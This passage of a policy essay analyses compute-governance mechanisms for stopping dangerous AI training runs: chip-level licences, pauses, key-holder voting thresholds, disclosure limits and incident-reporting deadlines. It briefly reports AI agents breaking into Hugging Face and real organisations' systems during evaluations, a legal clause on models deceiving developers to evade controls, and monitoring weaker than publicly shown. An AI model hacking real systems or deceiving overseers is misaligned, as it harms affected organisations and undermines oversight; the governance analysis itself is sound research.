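Under verification only, chips prove claims about the work they have done but don't block any work. An abusive overseer gains little from this, because the owner always knows which claim the overseer wants proved and can refuse, and a government can punish the refusal only with powers it already had. An honest overseer who suspects a novel dangerous run gets some help in judging it, because engineers can program the hardware to prove claims that nobody had thought of when it was made. But stopping the run depends on law, pressure or the developer's goodwill. Aarne and Petrie also warn that if an agreement based on verification only collapsed, every party would still hold unrestricted chips and could turn to the forbidden methods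 at once.

With a ruleset, all chips enforce the same rules automatically, so an overseer who wants to silence one critic has to find a rule that hurts the critic and hardly anyone else, which is possible but difficult. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a ruleset also makes honest oversight harder, because enforcing rules entirely on the chip requires a program that decides, from technical facts alone, whether any computation is dangerous. They doubt that this is fully feasible. Harm often depends on what people do with a result, and a search for flaws in software looks the same whether its owner means to repair them or exploit them. The rules would also have to cover technology that its own developers don't yet fully understand. Their compromise is to ban a few kinds of training outright and to expect developers of other powerful models to share test results. That is sensible for dangers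 people can already name, but a new kind of dangerous run would comply with the bans, and overseers would again have to judge it from test results that are open to dispute.

Some protections against bad rules make this problem worse. In a "ratchet", rules can only be loosened, which would stop future governments from adding oppressive rules but also stop future overseers from adding necessary ones. Aarne and Petrie also consider a ban on future rules that favour particular states, but find it difficult to define the ban precisely enough for a machine to apply, which suggests that abuse is about as hard to define in code as danger.

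Discretionary enforcement requires no definitions, and an authority can refuse a licence for a particular device for any reason or none. Of the three arrangements, only this one lets an overseer stop a suspicious-looking run that breaks no rule. It is also the easiest to abuse. No redesign will fully remove that risk while keeping the benefit, because an overseer who can act on suspicions that nobody could write down in advance can also act on grudges.

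Small technical choices can create this power. O'Gara and colleagues recommend that each licence name the device it is for, so that an owner can't copy one licence onto many chips. This prevents fraud, but it also lets the issuer choose whose chips to leave without a licence.

Designers can limit some of the overseer's discretion. Under a region lock, chips can send their location requests anonymously, so that the people running the server don't know whose requests they are ignoring. Petrie and colleagues note that the authority could still ignore every anonymous request until owners identified themselves. It is safer to let chips accept servers run by several states, because then no single state can cut them off. These safeguards also constrain an honest overseer. To stop one run, it would have to switch off the servers for a whole area and persuade the other states to do the same.

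### Three kinds of narrowness

People who ask for "narrow" powers may want to limit whom overseers can single out, which computations they can stop, or how long a stop lasts. The proposed mechanisms differ considerably on each of these limits.

| Power | Can it single out one user? | What does it stop? | When does the stop end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region lock with anonymous requests | Only by location | Everything on the affected chips | When the servers respond again |
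| Embedded off-switch | Yes, if the authoriser knows who is asking | Everything on the chip | When the authoriser issues a new licence |
| Device-specific flexHEG licence | Yes | Everything, or only the activities that need a licence | When the authority issues a new licence |
| flexHEG rule | Only through a rule that happens to fit one user | Whatever the rule describes | When the rule says so |

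Limits on which computations overseers can stop hamper them most when the danger is new, because somebody has to describe those computations in advance. Petrie hopes that later versions of the security blocks could license particular models or workloads, so that an overseer could stop a training run without stopping a hospital's software nearby. But the authoriser would have to know which workload is dangerous.

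A power can also be limited in degree. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) object that shutting down a whole chip also stops harmless work and creates a single point of failure. They propose slowing the chip instead, by restricting parts of its memory system. In their simulations of an Nvidia A100, cutting the chip's shared cache to an eighth of its size slowed the stage in which a model reads a prompt by up to 80% but barely affected the stage in which it writes the answer. Delaying the cache's responses slowed the writing stage more than the reading stage.

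The simulations were of finished models answering requests, so it is unclear how well the brake would work on training. If a similar brake did cut training speed by 80%, the last 35 hours of the million-chip run would take about 175 hours. An approval that takes 48 hours would then arrive more than five days before the run ended, instead of too late. Officials may also be more willing to slow a run on weak evidence than to stop it.

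Limits on how long a stop lasts hinder an honest overseer least, because one who needs more time can make the case again. Unfortunately, embedded off-switches handle this limit worse than any other. They measure a chip's allowance in operations rather than hours, so a chip that has used up its allowance cannot detect that two days have passed, and it stays off until someone issues a licence. A licence's expiry date restricts only the developer's permission to compute, so the overseer can still keep the chip off indefinitely.

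The guarantee processor could do better because it has a clock and runs programmable rules. Engineers could set it to require a signed "carry on" message from the overseer every few hours, pause large training runs if the message fails to arrive, and let them resume after 48 hours whatever the overseer does. The owner could not prevent such a pause by blocking signals. The rules would also need to cap the number of pauses in a year, or an overseer could impose one pause after another.

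### Pausing everyone at once

A blanket pause, which stops all covered chips alike, would suit an overseer who doesn't know where the danger lies. Petrie suggests that one might be called for if a frontier lab found that a common way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems capable of developing bioweapons. Any developer using that method could then be building such a system. An overseer who can pause all of them for 48 hours doesn't have to write a rule or identify the dangerous run. The overseer also can't easily use the pause to punish one newspaper or one rival, because it stops the chips of the overseer's friends too. Even Buterin, whose *d/acc* essay is popular with decentralists, has proposed a pause of this kind, which several parties would have to sign.

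One objection to a blanket pause is that nobody would dare to use it. Pausing every chip would also stop the finished models that hospitals and water companies rely on, so officials would want strong evidence first. Early evidence of a new danger is usually weak. In June 2026 OpenAI's on-call staff looked into a genuine alarm and decided not to stop a single evaluation. It is hard to imagine them, or any government, stopping the world's data centres on the same evidence. A blanket pause saves the time needed to write a rule or choose a target, but officials could easily lose all of that time looking for proof.

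Limiting the pause to training avoids most of the damage. A 48-hour pause is 1.4% of the length of a 145-day training run, and customers would not notice it. Aarne and Petrie suggest a similar split, in which chips for research and development are subject to a veto and chips that serve customers are restricted to a fixed set of uses.

The two kinds of work are hard to tell apart. Ansari cites software that recognised training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power draw and network traffic, but in cooperative conditions. Researchers have not systematically tested it against people who disguise their work. Reinforcement learning makes the distinction harder, because the model spends much of its training producing text and using tools, just as it does for customers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, so a pause on training would have left them running.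 A pause on everything could have stopped them during the days when nobody knew whose they were, but it would also have shut down Hugging Face's own investigation, which relied on an AI model.

An overseer with bad intentions can exploit the collateral damage from a blanket pause, because the pause hurts some people more than others. A country with few data centres loses little from a long pause. A company that finished its training run last week loses less than a competitor with a day to go. Owners of older chips without the mechanism lose nothing, so for years a pause would affect only those who had bought compliant hardware. An overseer who can choose when a pause starts can therefore time it to hurt a particular target. If the overseer can prolong the pause, they can ask for something in return for ending it.

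Aarne and Petrie discuss a closely related danger, in which chips lock because states can't agree on the next version of the rules. A state that had secretly freed its own chips from the mechanism could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign. They add that some people might welcome this leverage if it forced others to share the benefits of AI more equally or to accept more safety measures.

How much an overseer can extort depends mostly on how the pause ends. If training resumes automatically after 48 hours, and the rules cap the number of repeats, the overseer can threaten two days of disruption. That could still matter to a company rushing to meet a deadline, but it is a weak threat. If the chips can't restart without somebody's consent, that person gains leverage each day the pause lasts.

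The argument for a blanket pause holds for a short pause on large training runs that ends automatically, provided officials use it only when they can't tell which run is dangerous. When they do know, stopping that one run is far less disruptive, but they need a different protection against selective punishment. A pause limited to training is unsuitable for a system that is already acting in the world, and few officials would order a pause on everything in time.

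### Compute that nobody can switch off

Even a pause that ends on time would do harm if it covered all computing, and an abused licensing system could leave people without computers indefinitely. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose a baseline ruleset, which they compare to a bill of rights. It sets a minimum amount of computing that a chip always allows, even if the chip has no licence and its rules have expired.

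The minimum could be a size limit or a permanent list of approved workloads. Under a size limit, chips would run any computation in a small enough cluster, as long as its connection to the outside was too slow for it to serve as part of a larger machine. Aarne and Petrie would set the limit at roughly the size a malicious actor could assemble from unrestricted chips anyway, so the guarantee would add little to what such an actor could do. Under a permanent list, authorities could sign a specific workload as safe, such as answering questions with a particular model and its safeguards, and chips would run it on clusters of any size.

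The minimum would leave a critic of the government with enough compute to run small models, even if the licensing office disliked the criticism. Hugging Face might have been able to continue its investigation during a blanket pause if its machines had been within the size limit. The minimum also makes it harder for states to blackmail each other, because a country whose licences lapsed would lose its frontier research but keep the approved models its hospitals use.

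The guarantee is worth having only if nobody can revoke it, but that also makes it hard to correct. Petrie and colleagues concede that engineers could not reliably fix bugs in the baseline later, and that people may learn how dangerous an approved model is only long after its release. If the novel danger came from a model on the permanent list, a pause would not apply to it.

A fixed minimum also becomes more powerful as algorithms improve. The lowest rate Barnett gives is a threefold improvement a year. At that rate, a cluster that was harmlessly small when its chips were made could, five years later, do work that would originally have needed a cluster 243 times its size.

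A training run spread over many small clusters would also be out of overseers' reach, since each cluster would qualify for the guarantee separately. How much this matters depends on whether such training can keep up with the frontier. Overseers could lower the minimum to narrow this gap, but users would then have less protection.

A minimum defined by speed would avoid this gap. Ansari describes a scheme from RAND in which a chip whose licence expires falls back to 1% of its normal performance. The last tenth of a 145-day run would then take almost four years instead of two weeks, and dividing the chips into small groups wouldn't help the developer, because every chip would be equally slow. But a model running at 1% of its usual speed would be practically useless to a hospital. The guaranteed small cluster protects ordinary users much better, and Petrie and colleagues accept that conventional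 intelligence agencies will still have to find dangerous work below the size limit.

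## Deciding how many parties must agree

Hardware determines what overseers could do to a chip, but a regime must also decide how many of them have to agree before they do it. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the classic analysis of this choice in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They asked which voting rule a self-interested person would want for a group before anyone knows who will win later votes.

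### The price of agreement

Such a person faces two costs. The external cost is the harm they expect from decisions that other members take against their interests. It is highest when any member can act for the whole group. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town in which any resident can order road repairs and everyone pays for them through a property tax. Residents would keep ordering repairs to their own streets, and the town would spend far too much on roads. The external cost falls as more members have to agree, and it reaches zero at unanimity because everyone can veto whatever would hurt them.

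The decision cost is the time and effort that members spend on reaching agreement. It rises with the number who must agree, and rises steeply near unanimity. If a proposal needs the votes of all nine members, any of them can gain by holding out for a favour, whereas if it needs only five, the others can ignore that member and ask somebody else. If C(k) is the external cost when k members must agree and D(k) is the decision cost, the best rule is the k that minimises C(k) + D(k).

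Buchanan and Tullock argue in their chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* that a rational person would always insist on unanimity if reaching agreement took no time or effort. They concede in *The Costs of Decision-Making* that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if saving that time and effort were all that mattered. The best rule between these extremes depends on what the group is deciding. They expect people to want something close to unanimity for decisions that could take away their property rights, and less demanding rules for most ordinary public services. A compute regime could likewise require many more parties to agree to a permanent ban than to a two-day pause.

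A veto over group decisions protects its holder from what the group does, but not from what other people do on their own. Buchanan and Tullock point out that complete protection would require unanimity for private decisions as well as public ones. For AI, that would mean the shared start switch, under which nobody may begin a large run without everyone's consent. If unanimity is required only to stop a run, one key-holder who refuses to sign leaves all the others exposed to it.

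### Nine key-holders

Buchanan and Tullock drew their curves without numbers. A simple model can supply some. Suppose a regime has nine key-holders, and each has a 0.1 probability of being captured, in which case they will sign an abusive stop. Suppose also that each has a 0.8 probability of being ready to sign in time when a stop is justified. If the key-holders are independent of one another, the binomial formula gives the probability that at least k out of n are captured, or ready, where p is the probability for each one:

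P(at least k) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people out of n. Under a k-of-9 rule, captured holders can order a stop if there are at least k of them, and they can block one if there are at least 10 − k.

| Rule | Captured holders can order a stop | Captured holders can block a stop | Enough are ready in time (readiness 0.8) | Enough are ready in time (readiness 0.95) |
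|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-9 | 5.3% | 0.0003% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |
| 5-of-9 | 0.09% | 0.09% | 98.0% | over 99.99% |
| 6-of-9 | 0.006% | 0.8% | 91.4% | 99.9% |
| 7-of-9 | 0.0003% | 5.3% | 73.8% | 99.2% |
| 9-of-9 | 0.0000001% | 61.3% | 13.4% | 63.0% |

Moving from 5-of-9 to 7-of-9 makes an abusive stop, which was already unlikely, about 300 times less likely. But a justified stop now comes too late about a quarter of the time, instead of once in fifty. Most of that increase comes from key-holders who are asleep, travelling or not answering the phone. A duty rota with deputies is inexpensive by the standards of this field, and a regime that uses one to raise each key-holder's readiness to 0.95 can make justified stops in time 99.2% of the time under the 7-of-9 rule.

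A rota doesn't help when key-holders are awake but captured. Under 7-of-9, a company can block a stop to its own dangerous run by winning over three key-holders, and the chance that at least three are captured is 5.3%. The readiness columns don't account for capture. If captured key-holders always refuse to sign a justified stop, each key-holder signs in time with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the 7-of-9 rule succeeds 52% of the time without the rota and 87% with it. For 5-of-9, the figures are 92% and 99.5%.

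These figures allow a rough version of Buchanan and Tullock's calculation for a period with one real emergency and one opportunity for abuse, which captured holders will take if there are enough of them to meet the threshold. With readiness at 0.8, raising the threshold from five to six lowers the chance of abuse by 0.083 percentage points and raises the chance of missing the emergency by 6.6 points. The higher threshold is then worthwhile only if a wrongful stop does at least about 80 times as much harm as a missed emergency. With readiness at 0.95, it is worthwhile if a wrongful stop does at least three-quarters as much harm as a missed emergency. Allowing for captured holders who refuse to sign would favour lower thresholds.

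A wrongful two-day pause on one training run could hardly do 80 times as much harm as failing to stop a dangerous one, but an open-ended shutdown might. The model therefore supports a fairly low threshold for brief, narrow stops and a high one for anything lasting. A regime could do both by requiring a larger majority the longer a stop lasts.

### When key-holders fail together

All of this depends on the key-holders being independent, and they may well not be. A single flaw in the signing software could expose every key, one powerful government could pressure every key-holder, or they could all believe the same false report.

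Suppose there is a 2% chance of an event that captures all nine key-holders at once, and that each key-holder's overall chance of capture is still 10%. The chance that captured key-holders can order a stop is then 2.03% under a 5-of-9 rule and 2.00% under a 7-of-9 rule, so requiring two more signatures barely reduces the risk. The 7-of-9 figure is more than 6,000 times what it would be if captures were independent. The Ronin network, a cryptocurrency system that thieves robbed in 2022, used a 5-of-9 rule, but one company controlled four of the keys and had been given the use of a fifth.

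Governments could create the same problem openly. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie consider splitting each state's votes among several independent representatives, but expect states to make their representatives vote together. If three states appoint three key-holders each and all three vote as their government tells them, a 5-of-9 threshold requires any two states to agree, and a 7-of-9 threshold requires all three. If each state has an independent 10% chance of being captured, the chance of an abusive stop is 2.8% under the lower threshold and 0.1% under the higher one. But under the higher threshold any one state can block a justified stop, so the chance that a captured state could do so is 27%. A designer should therefore count the parties that could plausibly disagree with each other rather than the keys.

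Key-holders may also be unavailable at the same time. They share weekends and public holidays, and a fault in one messaging system could cut them all off. In a novel emergency they must be convinced as well as reachable, so a 0.8 chance that each will sign looks optimistic. If each independently had an even chance of signing, 5-of-9 would succeed half the time and 7-of-9 only 9% of the time. In practice they would probably all read the same briefing and reach the same conclusion, so the quality of the briefing could matter more than the threshold.

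The obvious remedy is to choose key-holders who differ in nationality, employer and equipment. Aarne and Petrie say that a larger and more diverse group guards better against abuse but takes longer to agree. If every member can veto new restrictions, the least cautious member also sets the standard for everyone, and a larger group is likely to include someone even less cautious.

### What happens if nobody signs

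In the model so far, a run continues until enough key-holders sign a stop. Under licensing, the chips instead stop unless enough key-holders sign permission to continue. If a chip needs r signatures out of n to keep running, n − r + 1 refusals will stop it. When r equals n, one refusal is enough, and when r is one, every key-holder has to refuse.

Under Buterin's proposal in *d/acc*, a trusted component in industrial-scale AI hardware would let the hardware run only if three major international bodies had all signed that week. At least one of the bodies would have to be unaffiliated with any military. The signatures would be the same for every device, so there would be no practical way to keep one user's chips running while stopping another's. Anybody could check this if the chips also required proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to alter.

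He would use it only if he became convinced that liability rules, his preferred approach, were not "muscular" enough. He wants to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical time, so that people can prepare. He thinks that militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and that ordinary regulation would exempt them, whereas a chip that accepts only a universal signature makes exemptions difficult. He counts the nuisance of going online every week as an advantage, because it would discourage anyone from extending the scheme to consumer devices. He admits that the scheme has gaps and would only buy time, since a computation that needs a supercomputer today will probably fit on a laptop in five years.

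One worried body can trigger this pause alone by refusing to sign, but its refusal has no effect until the current week's signatures lapse, which could take up to seven days. That may be too late in an emergency. Suppose the million-chip run from the earlier example has 35 hours to go when the danger comes to light. If that happens at a random moment in the week, the signatures will lapse before the run ends only about 21% of the time. A few days' wait hardly matters for the pause of a year or two that Buterin has in mind.

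Making the chips easy to stop creates risks. If each body has a 10% chance of being captured, there is a 27% chance that at least one captured body could halt the world's industrial AI hardware. Bodies can also stop the chips by mistake. If each one fails to sign on time in one week out of a thousand, the chance of an accidental stop in any given year is about 14%.

The flexHEG licence, by contrast, needs a signature from only one of several states. With five states, an abusive government can't switch off a rival's chips as long as another state signs for them, and a missed signature does no harm. But four honest states also can't stop a run that the fifth wants to protect. The licence is therefore a good safeguard against political punishment but a poor emergency brake, especially when the dangerous run belongs to one of the states that can sign.

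The rules on flexHEG chips change only if approvers agree. In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, all of them must sign each update. Approvers are major states or groups of states, and smaller states could share one approver's seat. The old rules apply until all of them sign, so a single approver can protect a run that those rules allow by refusing to sign new restrictions. But the old rules also expire, and after that a single approver can lock everybody's chips by refusing to sign.

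To remove that threat, Aarne and Petrie would let a majority of the approvers, or even a single one, extend the life of the old rules. They warn that if one signature is enough, a state could cheat. All the states could sign a stricter update after learning of a new danger, and then one of them could secretly extend the old rules and keep using them in some of its own data centres. Its chips could not detect that a newer update exists. Requiring a majority makes this harder but lets a smaller coalition threaten to block an extension, and with three approvers any two could do so. Another remedy is to keep each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

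| Mechanism | What would stop a run that the present rules allow | Longest wait after the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Buterin's weekly signatures, three bodies | One body refuses | One week |
| flexHEG licence that any of five states may sign | All five refuse | Until the current licence expires |
| flexHEG rule change, five approvers | All five sign | Until owners have to update, for example three months |
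| Expiry of flexHEG rules that three of five approvers can extend | No new rules, and three approvers refuse to extend the old ones | Until the current rules expire |

None of these mechanisms can stop AI computation quickly in an emergency. Where one party can act alone, it may have to wait a week, and the other mechanisms require both broad agreement and a wait. A regime that must act quickly needs a separate pause order, with its own approval threshold, that chips or operators carry out immediately.

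### A bank rescue in two days

Several parties can agree quickly when the law has already settled who they are and what they may do. In March 2023 two American banks, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, failed within days of each other. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits up to $250,000 and normally must handle a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, which can mean losses for customers with larger deposits. About 88% of the deposits at Silicon Valley Bank were uninsured, and regulators feared that if those customers lost money, customers of other banks would withdraw their deposits.

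The law allows an exception only if at least two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board recommend it in writing, and the Treasury Secretary then approves it after consulting the president. Both boards voted unanimously, and the process took roughly two days, according to *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress.

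When full, the two boards have five and seven seats, so the rule requires four votes out of five, five out of seven, and the Secretary's approval. Under the nine-key-holder model, if each person had an independent 0.8 chance of being ready, all three approvals would arrive in time only about half the time. One success doesn't refute that estimate, but it suggests that the model is wrong to treat readiness as fixed, because officials make themselves available when a bank collapse is front-page news.

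Preparation also helped. While the boards were still deciding, staff at the two agencies collected figures on withdrawals from other banks, and lawyers drafted the recommendations. Before the FDIC's board met, its lawyers sent the papers to officials at other agencies and revised them. The judging and authorising stages therefore overlapped. The officials also had a weekend, when most banks are shut and a run slows down. This helped them in roughly the way a short pause would help AI overseers.

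The approvals were less independent than one would expect from the number of signatures. The FDIC and the Federal Reserve shared their information and gave the same six reasons, and the Treasury consulted both. The Treasury's staff also heard from asset managers and the venture capital industry, whose clients and companies stood to lose money. Asking the people affected is not improper, but it shows how one interested group could influence several of the parties that must agree, all in the same weekend.

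The FDIC estimates that the decision cost it $16.7 billion that uninsured depositors would otherwise have lost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026). GAO judged that the rescue probably helped to prevent further instability, but could not separate its effect from that of an emergency lending programme that the Federal Reserve announced at the same time. The case is good evidence that a demanding rule can work in 48 hours, but weaker evidence about novel dangers, since regulators had seen bank runs before and Congress had written an exception for them in 1991.

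### Two treaties with opposite defaults

Two arms control treaties from the 1990s offer a cleaner comparison of defaults, because they deal with the same problem in opposite ways. Each lets a country that suspects a violation demand an inspection on another's territory, and each has an executive council that can block the inspection.

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council's 41 members (31 votes) oppose it within 12 hours of receiving the request. They may block it only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. The council's deliberations may not delay the inspectors, who begin preparing as soon as the request meets the formal requirements.

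Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, at least 30 of the council's 51 members must vote for an inspection within 96 hours before it can go ahead. Otherwise, the inspectors stop preparing. Suppose that in each council half the members favour an inspection, a quarter oppose it and a quarter don't vote. The chemical inspection would go ahead because its opponents are about 20 votes short of blocking it, but the nuclear inspection would not, because its supporters are four or five votes short of approving it.

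*Article IV*, a commentary on the test-ban treaty's verification rules, describes the negotiators' long dispute over "red-light" and "green-light" systems. In a red-light system an inspection goes ahead unless the council stops it, and in a green-light system it goes ahead only if the council approves. The United States wanted a red-light system because evidence of a nuclear test can disappear while diplomats argue. China, India, Pakistan, Russia, Israel and others feared that their rivals would use inspections to harass them or spy on military sites, so they wanted a green-light system requiring a two-thirds or three-quarters majority. The same worries divide people over compute, except that the danger of delay is that a training run will finish, not that evidence will be lost.

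ACRONYM's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a history of the negotiations by a disarmament institute, recounts how the negotiators settled on 30 votes. The chairman's draft required a simple majority, which the United States disliked but said it could accept. China would accept three-fifths, and its ambassador made clear in August 1996 that it could not sign without this concession. The United States gave way. China's tactic resembles the bargaining Buchanan and Tullock describe, since the treaty needed every nuclear power and China could demand a concession in return for its consent.

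Australia, building on a French idea, had proposed that the default should depend on the evidence. If a request drew on the treaty's shared network of monitoring stations, the inspection would go ahead unless two-thirds of the council objected. If it rested only on one country's intelligence, two-thirds would have to approve it. The negotiators didn't adopt this, but it would suit compute oversight well. An alarm from monitors that all the key-holders trust could pause a run unless the key-holders voted to let it continue, while a government acting on its own secret intelligence would have to win a vote. A government that wanted to fake an emergency would have to deceive the shared monitors.

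Under the test-ban treaty, the default changes once an inspection is under way. The inspectors must report within 25 days, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of the council votes within 72 hours to stop it. More intrusive steps need new approval. Drilling for radioactive samples, for example, requires a majority vote. Both treaties also discourage false accusations. The chemical weapons treaty's council can consider charging the accuser for the inspection, and the test-ban text published by the CTBTO, the treaty's organisation, allows the council to suspend an abuser's right to request inspections or to sit on the council.

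Neither system has had a real test. The nuclear treaty has never entered into force. The chemical convention took effect in 1997, and in its first two decades no state requested a challenge inspection, although the rules made one very easy to get. After the United States and its allies bombed Syrian chemical-weapons sites in April 2018, the arms-control expert Paul Walker asked why Washington had not demanded an inspection first if it knew enough to choose the targets. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) takes up his question. The usual explanations for states' general reluctance include that an accuser might have to reveal secret sources and would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing.

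A default in favour of action therefore doesn't guarantee action, because someone still has to make the request openly. Under Buterin's scheme, one body would have to take the blame for stopping the world's AI industry, and it might hesitate for the same reasons that governments have hesitated. If an alarm from shared monitors could start the process, no one would have to accuse anyone.

### A fault that had to wait for a vote

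Compound is a cryptocurrency lending service that runs as software on the Ethereum network. Holders of its token, COMP, vote on changes to the code. In late September 2021 they approved an update with a mistake that let some users claim far more COMP in rewards than they had earned. About 280,000 tokens, worth roughly $80 million, were at risk.

The developers understood the problem within hours but could not fix it, because every change had to go through about seven days of review, voting and waiting, and nobody had the power to shorten the process. A few days later, with the faulty code still running, somebody used a function open to the public to move about 200,000 more tokens into the pool that the code was giving away. Of the five stages of a response, detection and judging were quick but authorising took a week, almost the reverse of what happened at OpenAI.

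The nine-key-holder model does not cover this kind of failure, because in it a response is late only when too few people are ready. A fixed waiting period adds its full length to the response time however many parties must agree, so the delay at Compound would have been the same even if every voter had agreed in the first minute.

Compound's voters had good reasons for the wait. It gives users time to read a change and withdraw their money if they don't trust it, which protects them even from a captured majority. Beanstalk, another cryptocurrency project, had a much faster emergency vote, and a thief used it to empty the project in 2022. But the reasons for delaying a rule change mostly don't apply to a brief stop. Users don't need a week's notice before somebody pauses a bonus scheme, because the pause doesn't change the terms on which the software holds their money.

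A small group of key-holders at Compound could suspend several of the service's functions, including new borrowing, without waiting for a vote. The designers had not included reward payments among these functions, presumably because nobody expected them to be dangerous. If the group had also been able to pause rewards for a week, it could have limited the damage that same day. A thief who stole the group's keys could have used that power to delay people's rewards for a week, but could not have taken their deposits.

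## Deciding what may be known and told

Compound's developers could show voters exactly what was wrong with its code, because software on Ethereum is public. Key-holders voting on a training run will rarely have that advantage. The company that owns the code, data and weights wants to keep them from competitors, and the country where they are held often wants to keep them from rival countries. Most designs therefore limit disclosure, which can mean either of two quite different rules.

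### Learning and telling

Rules can limit what overseers may find out about a computation and what they may tell key-holders, courts or the public. Overseers who aren't allowed to examine a computation are slow to notice and judge a danger. Even if they can examine it, a ban on sharing what they find could mean that they understand the danger within hours but then spend days failing to persuade people who haven't seen the evidence.

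Preparing records for an outsider can expose gaps in a company's own search. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of its models' hacking tests and found three cases in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. It found a fourth, from January, only in August, while gathering records to share with METR. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search had missed a whole set of records. Anthropic could read its own files all along, so disclosure limits did not cause the delay.

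A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about missing passages in a METR report on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied in a letter of 4 December 2026 that the company could not hand over the full report because the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. White accepted that withholding them makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Anthropic took a week to refuse, about half the length of the million-chip run in the earlier example.

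Secrecy can protect a bad overseer as well as a developer. If officials may withhold their evidence from everyone, they can issue an order without giving reasons, like the unexplained letter Anthropic received in June 2026. Outsiders then can't tell whether the officials are responding to an emergency or acting on a grudge.

### Proving a claim without showing the evidence

Private verification lets a developer prove a claim about a model or a training run without revealing the code or weights. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a form that some recent chips already support:

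1. The developer and the overseer agree on a program that tests a model, and both read it.
2. The developer supplies the model and the overseer supplies the test questions, each hidden from the other.
3. The chip runs the program in a protected area that neither of them can look into.
4. The chip releases the final score and nothing else.

The board warns that this protection would probably not hold against every state.

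Guarantee processors could do something similar for a whole training run by reducing their receipts to a single statement. If the limit is 10^27 operations and the run has used 5×10^26, the overseer learns only that the run is under the limit. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, want such checks to run automatically, so that they finish quickly and no auditor has to handle the model. They compare the result to a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. With guarantee processors, the overseer also has to trust the hardware.

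A standing check works well for questions that somebody has thought to ask. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against bioweapons requests did not run on its contractors' roughly 133 million conversations with its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A standing check that every conversation had passed through the filters could have revealed the gap on the first day, without any outsider reading the chats.

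Nobody has written such a check for a novel danger. Petrie and colleagues concede that listing every worrying capability in advance will probably be difficult. An overseer can propose a new question during a run, but the developer will want to read the new program first to make sure it doesn't leak anything, which takes time when little is left.

An overseer can also combine answers to learn more than any single answer reveals. If it may ask whether the run's total is above any figure it chooses, each answer can halve the range in which the true total lies, so ten questions narrow it to about a thousandth of the original range, and twenty to about a millionth. Developers will therefore want a cap on the number of questions, but an overseer looking for a danger that nobody has described needs to ask many.

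Power meters and network monitors work even if no one has agreed beforehand on a question to ask, so they may well give the first sign of trouble. But as the UN board points out, they can't show what the chips are computing. Overseers with only these tools could notice something odd but have no way to find out what it is.

### Reporting deadlines

Some governments already require developers to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has passed a similar law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The table compares the main deadlines with the 14.5-day run.

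| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline | Share of a 14.5-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days | 103% |
| SB 53 | An incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 7% |
| RAISE Act | A safety incident | 72 hours | 21% |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 14% |
| EU code | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | 34% |
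| EU code | A death | 10 days | 69% |

California's ordinary reporting deadline is longer than the entire run. If a developer discovers the danger with 35 hours left, only the 24-hour report is due before the run ends, and filing it at the deadline leaves 11 hours for everything else.

Actual delays can be longer than these figures suggest, because the time is counted only from when the developer discovers an incident or determines that one has occurred. Reaching that point was the slow part in the OpenAI case, and a deadline of this kind doesn't speed up a company that doesn't think it has anything to report.

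SB 53 also mostly concerns events that have already hurt somebody. One exception is a clause covering a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A novel dangerous run could fall under that clause, but only if the developer detects the deception.

It would be unfair to judge these laws as emergency measures, since they were written for another purpose. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later policy, as *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains, and California still has to make sure that reports of serious incidents contain enough information. In November 2026 the state announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A compute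 regime could use the same reporting channels but would need its own deadlines, counted from the suspicious reading rather than from the developer's conclusion about it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports about its own models and shows outside reviewers a fuller version. In August 2026 it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They had much less faith in the safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

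Withholding that is awkward because a key-holder who had read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much, and the monitoring is supposed to raise the alarm. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, so the public saw the reviewers' verdict, though not the examples behind it.

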